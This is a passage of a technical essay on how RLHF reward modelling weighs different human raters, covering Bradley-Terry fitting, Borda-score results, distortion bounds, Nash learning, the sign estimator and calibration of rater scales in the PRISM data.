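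Client organisations are the raters most like the players in Sun and colleagues' game. They know the rule, care about the model and can sign a contract that includes payments, and the provider can check their size. An organised campaign among the public is harder to control because the fixed total applies to each account. Someone with ten accounts has ten units to allocate, so the developer also has to verify who is behind each account.

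## What training on comparisons does to raters' scales

Most reward models learn from comparisons, and a rater who only says which of two responses is better never reports utilities with a total to divide by. The way developers fit the model still gives each rater some weight in the result, even if nobody chose that weight.

### What one rater's choices identify

Suppose one rater compares the same responses so often that we know exactly how frequently each one beats each of the others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that this rater prefers y to y′ is

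β (u(y) − u(y′)).

This quantity is measured in logits. With a gap of 4 logits, for example, the rater picks the better response about 98% of the time. No amount of data from this rater reveals more than these products. Adding a constant to the utilities leaves the products unchanged, and so does doubling the utilities while halving β. The choices therefore determine neither the zero point needed to compute a sum nor the unit of utility.

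A consistent rater therefore looks exactly like a rater with strong preferences. In the ibuprofen example, the patient on warfarin values the answer with the drug warning 90 points above the friendlier one. If the patient's β is 0.05, the gap is 4.5 logits. Another rater prefers the friendlier answer by only 2 points, but if their β is 2.25, the gap is also 4.5 logits. Each picks their preferred answer about 99% of the time.

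Researchers who model individual raters usually interpret the multiplier as reliability. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each crowdworker a reliability from −1 to 1, where 1 means following the shared rewards, 0 means answering at random and −1 means working against them. The predicted choices depend only on the product of reliability and reward, so the method has to fix the scale by convention. After each round of fitting, it shifts the rewards to a mean of zero, rescales them to a root-mean-square of 1 and adjusts the reliabilities so that the predicted choices stay the same.

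*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar multiplier for a rater's rationality or expertise. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several methods of this type and notes that they give more influence to annotators with a large multiplier and discount those who choose almost at random. This weighting makes sense if everyone is trying to report the same underlying scores, because then a large multiplier can only mean accuracy. If raters have different values, a large multiplier may also mean that someone cares more. A lukewarm rater who chooses very consistently then gets as much influence as the patient.

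With enough comparisons from one person, a developer could fit that person's own rewards, set the lowest to zero and divide by the total. Dividing would cancel β, removing both the rater's consistency and the strength of their preferences. Suppose one rater's fitted rewards for three responses are 4, 2 and 0, and another's are 0.02, 0.01 and 0. The second rater's choices are nearly random, since even between the best and worst responses they pick the better one only 50.5% of the time. After the division, both raters have utilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

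### Rewards that do sum to one

There is a way to write the Bradley-Terry model with numbers that sum to one. Give each response a strength s(y) = exp(β u(y)). The chance that the rater prefers y to y′ is then

s(y) / (s(y) + s(y′)).

Dividing all the strengths by their total makes them sum to one, but it only subtracts the same constant from every β u(y) and leaves their differences unchanged. It therefore isn't unit-sum normalisation of the utilities, although it looks similar.

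The resulting numbers are choice probabilities. In the Plackett-Luce model, the usual extension of the model to more than two options, they give the chance that the rater would pick each response from the whole set. Unlike unit-sum utilities, they depend on β, as the table shows for a rater with utilities of 2, 1 and 0.

| Numbers that sum to one | Best response | Middle response | Worst response |
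|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-sum utilities, any β | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Choice probabilities, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Choice probabilities, β = 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Adding up choice probabilities across raters gives the expected number of first-choice votes for each response, which is plurality voting again.

### What standard pipelines normalise

Developers normalise rewards after pooling the raters. As Raj points out, the standard likelihood drops the index recording which annotator made each choice, so by then no separate scales remain to adjust.

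Some of these steps only set the zero point of the reward scale. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, shifts the trained reward model's outputs so that the human-written reference summaries have an average reward of 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes subtracting the average reward of the language model's own responses, which makes training more stable. TRL, a widely used software library, has an option that penalises the reward model during training if its average output strays from zero.

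Other steps also set the unit. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source pipelines that use the PPO training algorithm convert rewards to z-scores, using the mean and standard deviation from a calibration dataset. Lambert also describes limiting rewards to the range from 0 to 1, which helps stability, though he considers z-scores more effective. Reward size matters because the training signal depends on how much the rewards vary. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) finds that an effective reward model needs enough variance as well as accuracy.

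Shifting or rescaling the reward doesn't change how much one rater counts compared with another on a given prompt. The single reward already combines every rater's influence, so the change applies to all of them equally.

Normalising rewards can change how much one prompt counts compared with another. *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (2025) normalises rewards differently depending on the training algorithm. For example, it uses the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for one question's responses with GRPO, and those of the whole batch with REINFORCE++. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) also converts rewards to z-scores within a batch.

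Suppose a batch contains two answers to a medical question, with rewards of 2 and −2, and two limericks, with rewards of 0.1 and −0.1. Normalising within each pair gives 1 and −1 for both pairs, so the better limerick is reinforced as strongly as the better medical answer. Normalising across the batch gives about 1.41 and −1.41 for the medical answers and 0.07 and −0.07 for the limericks. This is the same choice between narrow and broad normalisation, applied to the pooled reward instead of each person's utilities.

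Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO implicitly fits the same kind of reward differences, so it does no more to determine whose preferences count than explicit reward modelling does.

### Pooled training ranks responses by average win rate

The weights come from the fitting step. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that the standard fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score here is its average win rate, the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen response from the data.

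Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

1. Consider raising the reward of one response y slightly. The fit improves if y's average predicted win rate is below its actual average win rate, and gets worse if it is above.
2. At the best fit, no such change helps, so the two averages are equal for every response.
3. A response with reward t has an average predicted win rate equal to the average of σ(t − r(z)) over the responses z in the data, where σ is the logistic function. This rises whenever t rises.
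4. A response with a higher actual win rate must therefore have a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in step 2 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and lets each response have any reward. Real reward models compute rewards from shared parameters, which can break even basic guarantees. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 result showing that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can rank response A below response B even though every annotator prefers A, because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons.

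Developers can also change the rule before fitting, and many do so by replacing the individual judgements on each pair with the majority's choice. With unlimited data, the fit then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority votes they win, and a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

The Borda result makes it possible to compare pooled training with unit-sum. If all raters judge every pair equally often, each response's Borda score is an average of contributions from individual raters. Rater i contributes

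(1/m) Σ P(i prefers y to y′),

where the sum covers all m responses and a response has a chance of 1/2 against itself. For any two responses, the chances of preferring one and of preferring the other add up to 1. Each rater's contributions therefore total m/2, whatever their utilities are.

So pooled training does impose a fixed total on every rater, but on win rates instead of utilities. For example, raters 1 and 2 each scored A, B and C at 100, 80 and 20, and rater 3 scored them at 0, 0 and 10. We assume here that these scores are the raters' utilities and that each rater has a β of 0.05.

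| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| Rater 2 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 1.5 |
| Rater 3 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 1.93 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 4.5 |

A wins easily, whereas unit-sum selected C. Rater 3 has the same total as the others but barely distinguishes between the responses, so the gap between rater 3's highest and lowest contributions is 0.12, compared with 0.55 for rater 1. Unlike under unit-sum, a rater doesn't lose influence for liking many responses, because that raises the rater's utilities but can't raise all of their win rates at once.

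Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters never make mistakes, the size of their preferences doesn't matter. Each utility counts only through its percentile among that rater's utilities for all the responses. If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, this compresses the extremes, so a response they loathe scores only slightly lower than one they dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this may be good or bad, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

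All of this assumes that raters make equal numbers of comparisons. The standard fit gives equal weight to each comparison, not to each person, so someone who makes 1,000 comparisons has 100 times the weight of someone who makes ten on the same pairs. A developer can correct this by reweighting the comparisons, which has a much clearer justification than rescaling raters' utilities.

### How strong preferences get lost

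Suppose that a third of raters prefer response y to y′ by 4 logits, and the other two thirds prefer y′ by 1.05 logits. If everyone's β is 1, these are also the gaps in utility. The first group picks y 98.2% of the time and the second picks it 25.9% of the time, so the overall win rate of y is

(0.982 + 2 × 0.259) / 3 = 0.50.

The two options tie in the reward model's training data, but y's average utility is higher by (4 − 2 × 1.05) / 3 = 0.63. If the majority's preference were slightly stronger, at 1.2 logits, y would lose with a win rate of 48%, although its average utility would still be higher by 0.53.

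Making the minority's preference much stronger hardly helps them. If they preferred y by 40 logits instead of 4, its win rate would rise only from 50.0% to 50.6%, because they already pick it almost every time. The fitted reward gap would be about 0.02, while the average utility gap would be 12.6.

But y isn't necessarily the better response. The minority's 4 logits could also come from a utility gap of only 1 and a β of 4. If the majority's gap is still 1.05 with a β of 1, the average gap is (1 − 2 × 1.05) / 3 = −0.37, and y′ is the better response. The choices are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from comparisons whether the reward model has lost an important preference.

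The ibuprofen example shows how the size of β affects the outcome. Suppose the patient, whose gap is 90 points, and the lukewarm raters, whose gaps are 2 points, all have the same β and compare the two answers equally often.

| β | Patient picks the warning | Lukewarm rater picks the friendlier answer | Lukewarm raters needed to outvote the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 61% | 50.2% | 45 |
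| 0.05 | 99% | 52.5% | 20 |
| 0.2 | Almost always | 60% | 6 |
| 1 | Almost always | 88% | 2 |

The result is close to adding up the true utilities when choices are very noisy, and approaches a majority vote when they are very consistent. Adding up the true utilities takes 46 lukewarm raters. Contented raters, who value both answers at about 80, would have the same influence as lukewarm ones, whereas under unit-sum it took six lukewarm raters or 82 contented ones.

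Noise preserves intensity because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so win rates there rise almost in proportion to utility gaps. Halpern and colleagues explain that average win rates reveal average utility gaps only if the whole curve is a straight line. For any other curve, two populations can have the same win rates but different welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters always choose the response they prefer, no algorithm given only their pooled comparisons can always rank responses by average utility, even with unlimited data.

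They also find that the standard fit gets the order right if people's deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one, under a mild condition on its shape. The fit can get the order wrong when disagreement is spread unevenly over the responses, with a few responses mattering enormously to a few people. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants learns to leave out information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States, because most of the people rating it come from richer families and find the information slightly irritating.

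Siththaranjan and colleagues used a simulation to show how large the error can be. They numbered the options from 0 to 1. Each option a below 0.8 had utility a for everybody, while each option from 0.8 up had utility 2a or zero, with equal probability. The average utility is a in both cases, so option 1 is best. But the option just below 0.8 has a Borda score of about 0.9, while option 1 scores 0.55 because it ties for last place half the time. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda scores.

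They found signs of the same problem in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which half of the comparisons reflect which response is more helpful and the other half which is more harmless. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for one trained on both. The model trained on both was given no information about which standard a rater had applied. The experiment doesn't show that the Borda rule caused the difference, though, because any method of combining the two standards would have to trade one off against the other.

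### How much welfare pooling can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates the worst-case loss, measured by distortion, which is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare a method achieves. The paper assumes only that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. This is weaker than unit-sum, because non-negative utilities that sum to one can't exceed 1. It also allows one person to like every response and another to like none.

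They also assume that everybody chooses by the Bradley-Terry model with the same β. β is then the number of logits between a response worth 0 and one worth 1. Sharing β also sets how utilities compare between people, which normalisation would otherwise do, because a gap of 1 logit represents the same amount of utility for everyone. If the lukewarm raters are simply more consistent than the patient is, the calculation counts their consistency as welfare.

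If each person makes only one comparison, then with enough possible responses no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

The bound is about 2.5 when β is 5, and it comes from the shape of the logistic curve. For small gaps, each unit of utility adds β/4, or 1.25, to the chance of winning. A gap of a full unit adds only 0.49, because the chance starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1. Small preferences therefore count about 2.5 times as much per unit of utility as the largest ones.

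To see how this produces a loss, suppose that 2.47% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 97.53% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every response then has a 50% win rate against every other. The average utility of a is 0.0247 and that of any other response is 0.0098, so a is 2.5 times as good. But the data don't distinguish a from the others, so a method that has to choose among many responses will almost certainly fail to choose a.

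If each person makes several comparisons, a sufficiently elaborate method might detect which choices the same people tend to make. The bound still applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses a majority vote to every other response. This includes RLHF and Nash learning, an alternative that works directly with win rates.

This bound doesn't grow with the number of responses, unlike the unit-sum bounds for error-free rankings. The improvement comes from the noise in people's choices, which carries some information about how strongly they feel. The improvement disappears as β grows and people stop making mistakes. Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6 as a plausible value for β, assuming that people would pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. The bound is then 2.34, so a method that reaches it always achieves at least 43% of the best possible welfare.

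RLHF does worse than this. The table gives the figures for β = 5. Its range for RLHF follows from formulas that Gölz and colleagues prove. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

| Method | Without a limit on drift from the original model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Nash learning | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between 3.5 and 6.4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

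The exponential loss arises when the responses in the comparison data differ greatly from those the language model usually produces. In the proof, most people value response c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. Nearly all the comparisons that involve a or b are against c. Both usually lose, but the minority makes b win slightly more often, so b gets a higher reward than a.

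This does harm because the original language model almost never produces c, and the limit on drift keeps training from changing that. That leaves a and b, and training makes the model favour b. With the numbers in the proof, a is about 3 times as good as b when β is 5, and about 220 times as good when β is 10.

If developers choose the two responses in each comparison together, instead of drawing them independently, RLHF's distortion can have no upper limit, even for a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues see this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The leaderboard deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the pairs aren't independent.

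### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes the method that matches the lower bound. The method trains the language model using a preference model, which predicts how often people prefer one response to another, rather than a reward for each response. Two copies of the language model compete, each trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. Training results in a Nash equilibrium, a way of responding that no competitor can beat more than half the time. The paper tested its algorithms on text summarisation.

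With a fixed list of responses and no limit on drift, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, which voting theorists have studied since the 1960s. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always selects it. Otherwise, it mixes several. In the earlier example of duplicates, a beat b 64% of the time, b beat c 64% of the time, and c beat a 55% of the time. The equilibrium selects a and c about 42% of the time each, and b about 15%. Adding an exact copy of c changed the winner under the Bradley-Terry fit, but in the lottery the two copies only share c's 42%. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still affect the lottery, however close they are.

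The welfare guarantee has a short proof:

1. Let π be the equilibrium and π* the way of responding with the highest welfare. Since nothing beats π more than half the time, π wins at least half of its comparisons with π*.
2. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, the chance that π wins is at most 1/2 + (β/4) W(π) − (σ(β) − 1/2) W(π*), where W is average utility.
3. This can be 1/2 or more only if W(π*) / W(π) is at most (β/4) / (σ(β) − 1/2), which is the same number as the lower bound.

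The proof does not depend on how developers sampled the pairs, and it still holds when both π and π* have to stay close to the original model. That is why Nash learning avoids the exponential loss.

Nash learning's guarantee is still only the best available from limited information. In the example with a third and two thirds of raters, y and y′ each win half the time, so Nash learning has no more basis than RLHF for selecting y. The guarantee also depends on where zero is, because distortion is a ratio of welfare totals. Adding 0.5 to everyone's utilities would lower any method's distortion without changing its responses.

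### When the data match the original model

The exponential loss may be due more to the choice of comparison data than to RLHF itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier paper, analyses RLHF with bounded rewards. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency in the comparison data to its frequency in the original model's output. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion is of order β × B, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, it is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant.

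The example with a, b and c is consistent with this result, because its mismatch is enormous. When β is 5, the proof by Gölz and colleagues gives the original model a less than 1 in 10^128 chance of producing c, although c dominates the data. They didn't look for the smallest mismatch that causes harm, so a less extreme one may be enough. They had also left open what happens when the distributions match, and the newer paper answers that question in RLHF's favour. According to its lay summary, some loss is unavoidable with a mismatch, but it is "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

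In the standard procedure, developers sample the responses from the model they are about to train, so the distributions start out matching. Developers can't rely on this if they train on a public dataset of other models' responses or reuse comparisons from earlier rounds. A guarantee that RLHF is optimal up to a constant also allows it to be several times worse than Nash learning in the worst case. Both papers define welfare by utilities that everyone turns into choices at the same rate β, so a developer can't use either paper to decide whether a consistent rater deserves more weight.

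### The sign estimator

Another remedy keeps the single reward but changes how developers fit it. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) first work out whose preferences the standard fit discounts. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed. Under these assumptions, the standard fit recovers an average of people's feature weights, with each person counted in proportion to the variance of their choices.

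If someone picks a response 98% of the time, their choices on that pair have a variance of 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for someone who picks it half the time. The fit therefore gives confident people less weight. As a person's preferences grow strong, this weight shrinks about as fast as the preferences grow, so their contribution levels off. In one of the paper's examples, 70% of users prefer an option by 1 logit and 30% prefer the alternative by a larger amount M. The standard fit picks the majority's option however large M is.

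The sign estimator replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with a count of errors. It chooses the reward function that ranks the rejected response higher in the fewest recorded comparisons. The loss then depends only on the sign of the reward gap between the two responses, not its size.

Minimising the number of errors on comparisons recovers the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who likes a response more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. If two responses have the same average utility, the people who prefer one balance those who prefer the other, and each response wins half the time. Raising the average utility of one response pushes its win rate above half. The majority therefore always prefers the response with the higher average utility, and minimising the number of errors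 means following the majority.

Economists often assume symmetry, for example by modelling people's tastes as normally distributed. The standard fit can get the order wrong even under this assumption. When utilities are linear in the features, the sign estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. The best earlier methods for problems this general had errors that shrank with the d-th root of the number of comparisons, where d is the number of features. With 25 features, halving the error with those methods would take about 33 million times as much data.

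Aouad and colleagues tested the method on digital twins, which are simulated people calibrated to real users. They didn't impose symmetry. The method reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° with the standard fit to 41°, and the share of pairs on which the estimated preference differed from the population's average preference from 12% to 8%. An error of 41° is still large, and simulated people may disagree in more regular ways than real raters do.

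The sign estimator can't protect a minority with much more at stake, because such a population isn't symmetric. When a third of raters prefer y by 4 logits and two thirds prefer y′ by 1.2, the sign estimator follows the majority and ranks y′ first, although the average favours y. The patient would lose to the lukewarm raters in the same way. Even where symmetry holds, the method recovers the average of β × u, so a rater who chooses twice as consistently still counts for twice as much.

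## How much raters' scales differ, and what the differences mean

Comparisons don't show a rater's baseline, and they confound the strength of a preference with the rater's consistency. To see how people use a scale, researchers need a fair number of scores from each rater. PRISM is a public dataset that provides them.

### The PRISM scores

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through a crowdwork platform. Of these, 1,396 had conversations with language models, about six each. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, which up to four of 21 models answered, and rated each answer on a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 (Raj treats it as 0 to 100) but didn't display the number, so that earlier scores wouldn't anchor later ones.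 The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at a time. The dataset contains 68,371 scored responses, about 49 per person.

Kirk and colleagues chose a slider over simple comparisons partly because it lets people express how strongly they prefer something, but they concede that the scores carry "less interpersonal comparability" than rankings do. The slider also affected the scores, which bunch at 1, 50 and 100. Kirk and colleagues attribute the spike at 50 to people who never moved the slider. In the opening turn, most people's scores centred on the middle of the scale or a little above it and covered more than half of the scale. Scores in later turns were higher and closer together, which makes sense because the participant's favourite model wrote both answers.

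Participants wrote their own prompts and saw 14 of the 21 models on average, so a person with a high mean score may be generous or may just have asked easy questions. The Mehestan algorithm scales raters against one another using responses they have in common, so it would help little here.

### A slope and an offset for each rater

Raj gets around the lack of shared responses by comparing each person's scores with a reward model's outputs for the same responses. The reward model comes from pooled PRISM preferences. The method, PEBS, then fits a line for each rater j:

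score = αⱼ × reward + βⱼ + error.

The slope αⱼ is the number of points rater j adds for each extra unit of reward. The offset βⱼ is the rater's baseline, which is in effect their average score because Raj centres the rewards within each rater.

A line fitted to a handful of scores will mostly fit noise. PEBS therefore pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the population average, a technique called empirical-Bayes shrinkage:

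adjusted estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × population average, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's own estimate. For the PRISM offsets, τ² is about 116 and V is roughly 552 divided by the number of scores. A rater with six scores has a V of 92 and an ω of 0.56, so the estimate moves almost halfway to the population average. For a rater with 144 scores, the most in the sample, ω is 0.97 and the estimate barely moves.

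Raj tested this on held-out scores from 1,394 raters. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, in points on the slider.

| Calibration | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

The last method cuts the error by 8.58% compared with one common line, but the remaining error is still large, at 23 points on a 100-point slider. Shrinkage beats the common line once a rater has given about five scores, while separate lines without shrinkage need about 20 to match it. With around three scores, even shrinkage does worse than the common line. When Raj holds out whole conversations, the reduction in error falls to 5.88%, while a method that sorts raters into learned types achieves 8.13% on the same test.

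Calibration had no effect on accuracy at predicting which of two responses a rater prefers. Accuracy was 0.6834 with either the common line or shrinkage. If a rater's slope is positive, α × reward + β is higher for whichever response has the higher reward, so calibration doesn't change the predicted winner. One rater in the sample had a slightly negative slope, but this didn't alter the measured accuracy. Calibration can still change how confident a prediction is. Log loss on held-out pairs, which penalises misplaced confidence, fell by 5.7%, but a minority of raters accounted for the gain and the loss on a typical pair hardly changed.

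Retraining changes the model itself, not just how its outputs are interpreted. Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on the relabelled pairs. Pair accuracy for unseen users then rose by 12.9 percentage points with one base model and 8.8 with another.

Most of the 8.58% reduction in error comes from correcting the offsets. Correcting only the offsets reduces the error by 7.46%, and correcting only the slopes reduces it by 0.74%. The offsets help even if Raj shuffles the rewards at random, because a rater's average score helps predict their next score whatever the response. The true offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the slopes have a standard deviation of about 5 points per unit of reward. So if the reward model puts two responses one unit apart, a rater whose slope is one standard deviation above average will put them about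 5 points further apart than the average rater.

Demographics explain very little of the difference between raters' scales. Raj compared the fitted slopes and offsets with age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained significant, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variance. So a developer who wants to correct for generous raters has to adjust for each rater individually.

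### Where the method carried over and where it failed

Raj repeated the test on PluriHarms, in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts, and the error fell by 9.66%. The shared prompts make this cleaner evidence than PRISM that people use scales differently. But correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse, so offsets may not matter most in every dataset.

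Calibration brought almost no benefit on MultiPref, where annotators pick one of five ordered answers instead of moving a slider. Raj's formula, which uses a short pilot to forecast the benefit, predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. The formula assumes that rater effects follow a bell curve, which suits slider ratings better than a choice among five answers.

The largest failures came from HelpSteer2. The dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five scoring dimensions, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained on the coherence scores, calibration cut the error on coherence by 42% for the base model Phi-3-medium, but raised it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. With reward models trained on verbosity instead, calibration cut the error on coherence by between 41% and 44% for every base model.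 This variation is a risk for a developer who plans to use the method with an arbitrary reward model. Scoring dimensions aren't people, though, so the failures are weak evidence about human scales, and on PRISM itself the gain held up with three different reward models.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Correcting a rater's scale only makes sense if the scale stays the same over time. Raj tested this by fitting the lines to each person's earlier scores and predicting the last fifth, and the gain was still 7.55%. But the PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, so this probably shows only that people's scales are fairly steady over about an hour.

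Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked in PRISM for people who had scored nearly the same thing twice. They found 683 such pairs of scores and called 136 of them inconsistent because the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They give the average gap over all 683 pairs as 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with that count. If the other 547 pairs differ by less than 15 points, the 136 would have to differ by more than 58 on average. Only 65 of the 136 involved the same response, and someone who scores two different answers to one question 20 points apart isn't being inconsistent.

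The remaining evidence from PRISM is better, though anecdotal. In 44 cases, the same person gave the same model's response to the same prompt scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference to report. An untouched slider could explain some of these, since several of the examples include a score of exactly 50. The researchers picked the cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common such inconsistency is.

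PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. In the 281 cases where one person rated both prompts in a pair, the two harm scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. So one person's score for the same request can vary by more than the typical difference between two people's baselines. Most of this variation averages out over 49 scores, but not over four.

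Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. The scale's upper limit may partly explain this pattern, because a person who gives almost everything 100 has a high average and little room to be inconsistent. The raters' demographics, ideology and psychological traits predicted hardly any of the inconsistency, so developers can't screen for it in advance.

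People are also inconsistent when they compare answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them came back three days later to repeat 75 comparisons. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, rising to 74% when they had first called it "much better" and falling to 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

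These rates convert roughly into the terms of the Bradley-Terry model. If a person picks their preferred answer with probability p each time, they repeat their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 80%. That p corresponds to a gap of 1.4 logits. The gap is about 1.7 logits for "much better" and 0.9 for "slightly better". Ten people are too few for much confidence in the difference, but it suggests that the word "much" is informative. However, a gap in logits is the product of the person's utility gap and their consistency, and repeating the comparisons doesn't separate the two.

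*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters' judgements also shift with their working conditions. Someone who has spent days reading distressing material might start to favour answers that offer immediate, unqualified comfort. Suppose that a fifth of all comparisons come from raters in this state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer as a result. An even split then becomes 53% to 47%, and the fitted reward gap is 0.12. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by 3.3. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions wouldn't help, because the errors consistently favour the comforting answer.

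Nobody has measured such an effect, and the numbers are only illustrations. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether raters' choices drift within a session or after a run of upsetting prompts. If they do, a single slope and offset per rater would average over those changes.

### Response styles

Survey researchers call lasting habits of this kind response styles, meaning particular ways of using a scale whatever the question is about. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) measures two aspects of response style from each participant's 36 ratings from 1 to 5. The average rating measures acquiescence, the tendency to agree or to rate highly, and the share of 1s and 5s measures extremity. These correspond loosely to Raj's offset and slope.

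The researchers then converted each person's ratings to z-scores and compared the cultural groups again. Z-scores remove each person's average and spread, so the remaining differences concern only which items a group rated above others. That was what the researchers wanted to know. Adding up welfare also requires knowing how far apart a person's ratings are in units that mean the same for everyone, and z-scores remove any information the ratings contained about that.

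The measure of extremity also has a weakness, which is that it can't distinguish habit from strong opinion. A person who gives eighteen 1s and eighteen 5s scores 100%, even if they really do love half the items and hate the rest. Asking about many unrelated things helps, because few people feel strongly about everything. If a PRISM participant gives 1s and 100s even to polite greetings, the cause is probably habit, but if they do so only for answers about abortion, the scores may well reflect their opinions.

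### Strong preferences or a habit of using the ends

The difficulty goes deeper than noise. Suppose each rater's score is

score = offset + slope × utility,

where everyone's utility is in the same unit. Doubling a rater's utilities and halving their slope gives exactly the same scores. If a rater puts two responses 60 points apart, the gap in utility could be 60 with a slope of 1, or 20 with a slope of 3. More scores from the same person would pin down the 60 points more precisely without distinguishing between these two cases.

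How we interpret differences between raters' scales can change which response wins. Suppose rater 1 scores response A at 90 and B at 30, while raters 2 and 3 each score A at 40 and B at 60.

| Why rater 1's scores are further apart | Rater 1's utility gain from A | Raters 2 and 3's combined gain from B | Higher welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger preference, same slope | 60 | 40 | A |
| Same strength of preference, slope three times as steep | 20 | 40 | B |

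A model that predicted all six scores perfectly would fit both rows equally well, so a developer can't use prediction error, however low, to determine which row is true.

Raj explains the slopes in two different ways. The paper first presents them as differences in how people convert a shared reward into points, as opposed to disagreement about content. Its limitations section then attributes most of their variance to "between-rater value differences" because the signal-to-noise ratio is 15.6. A high ratio shows that the slopes differ reliably, but it can't distinguish a strong preference from a lifelong habit of using the ends of the scale, which would be just as reliable.

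The model is also silent on the cases where the choice of weights matters most. If every rater's score is a slope times one shared reward plus an offset, the total for response y is

reward(y) × (sum of slopes) + (sum of offsets).

If the raters' slopes sum to a positive number, the response with the highest reward wins, whatever the individual slopes are. The model puts all real disagreement between raters in the error term. PEBS can predict that one person will write 80 where another writes 60, but in this model, choosing responses by the shared reward leaves nobody worse off.

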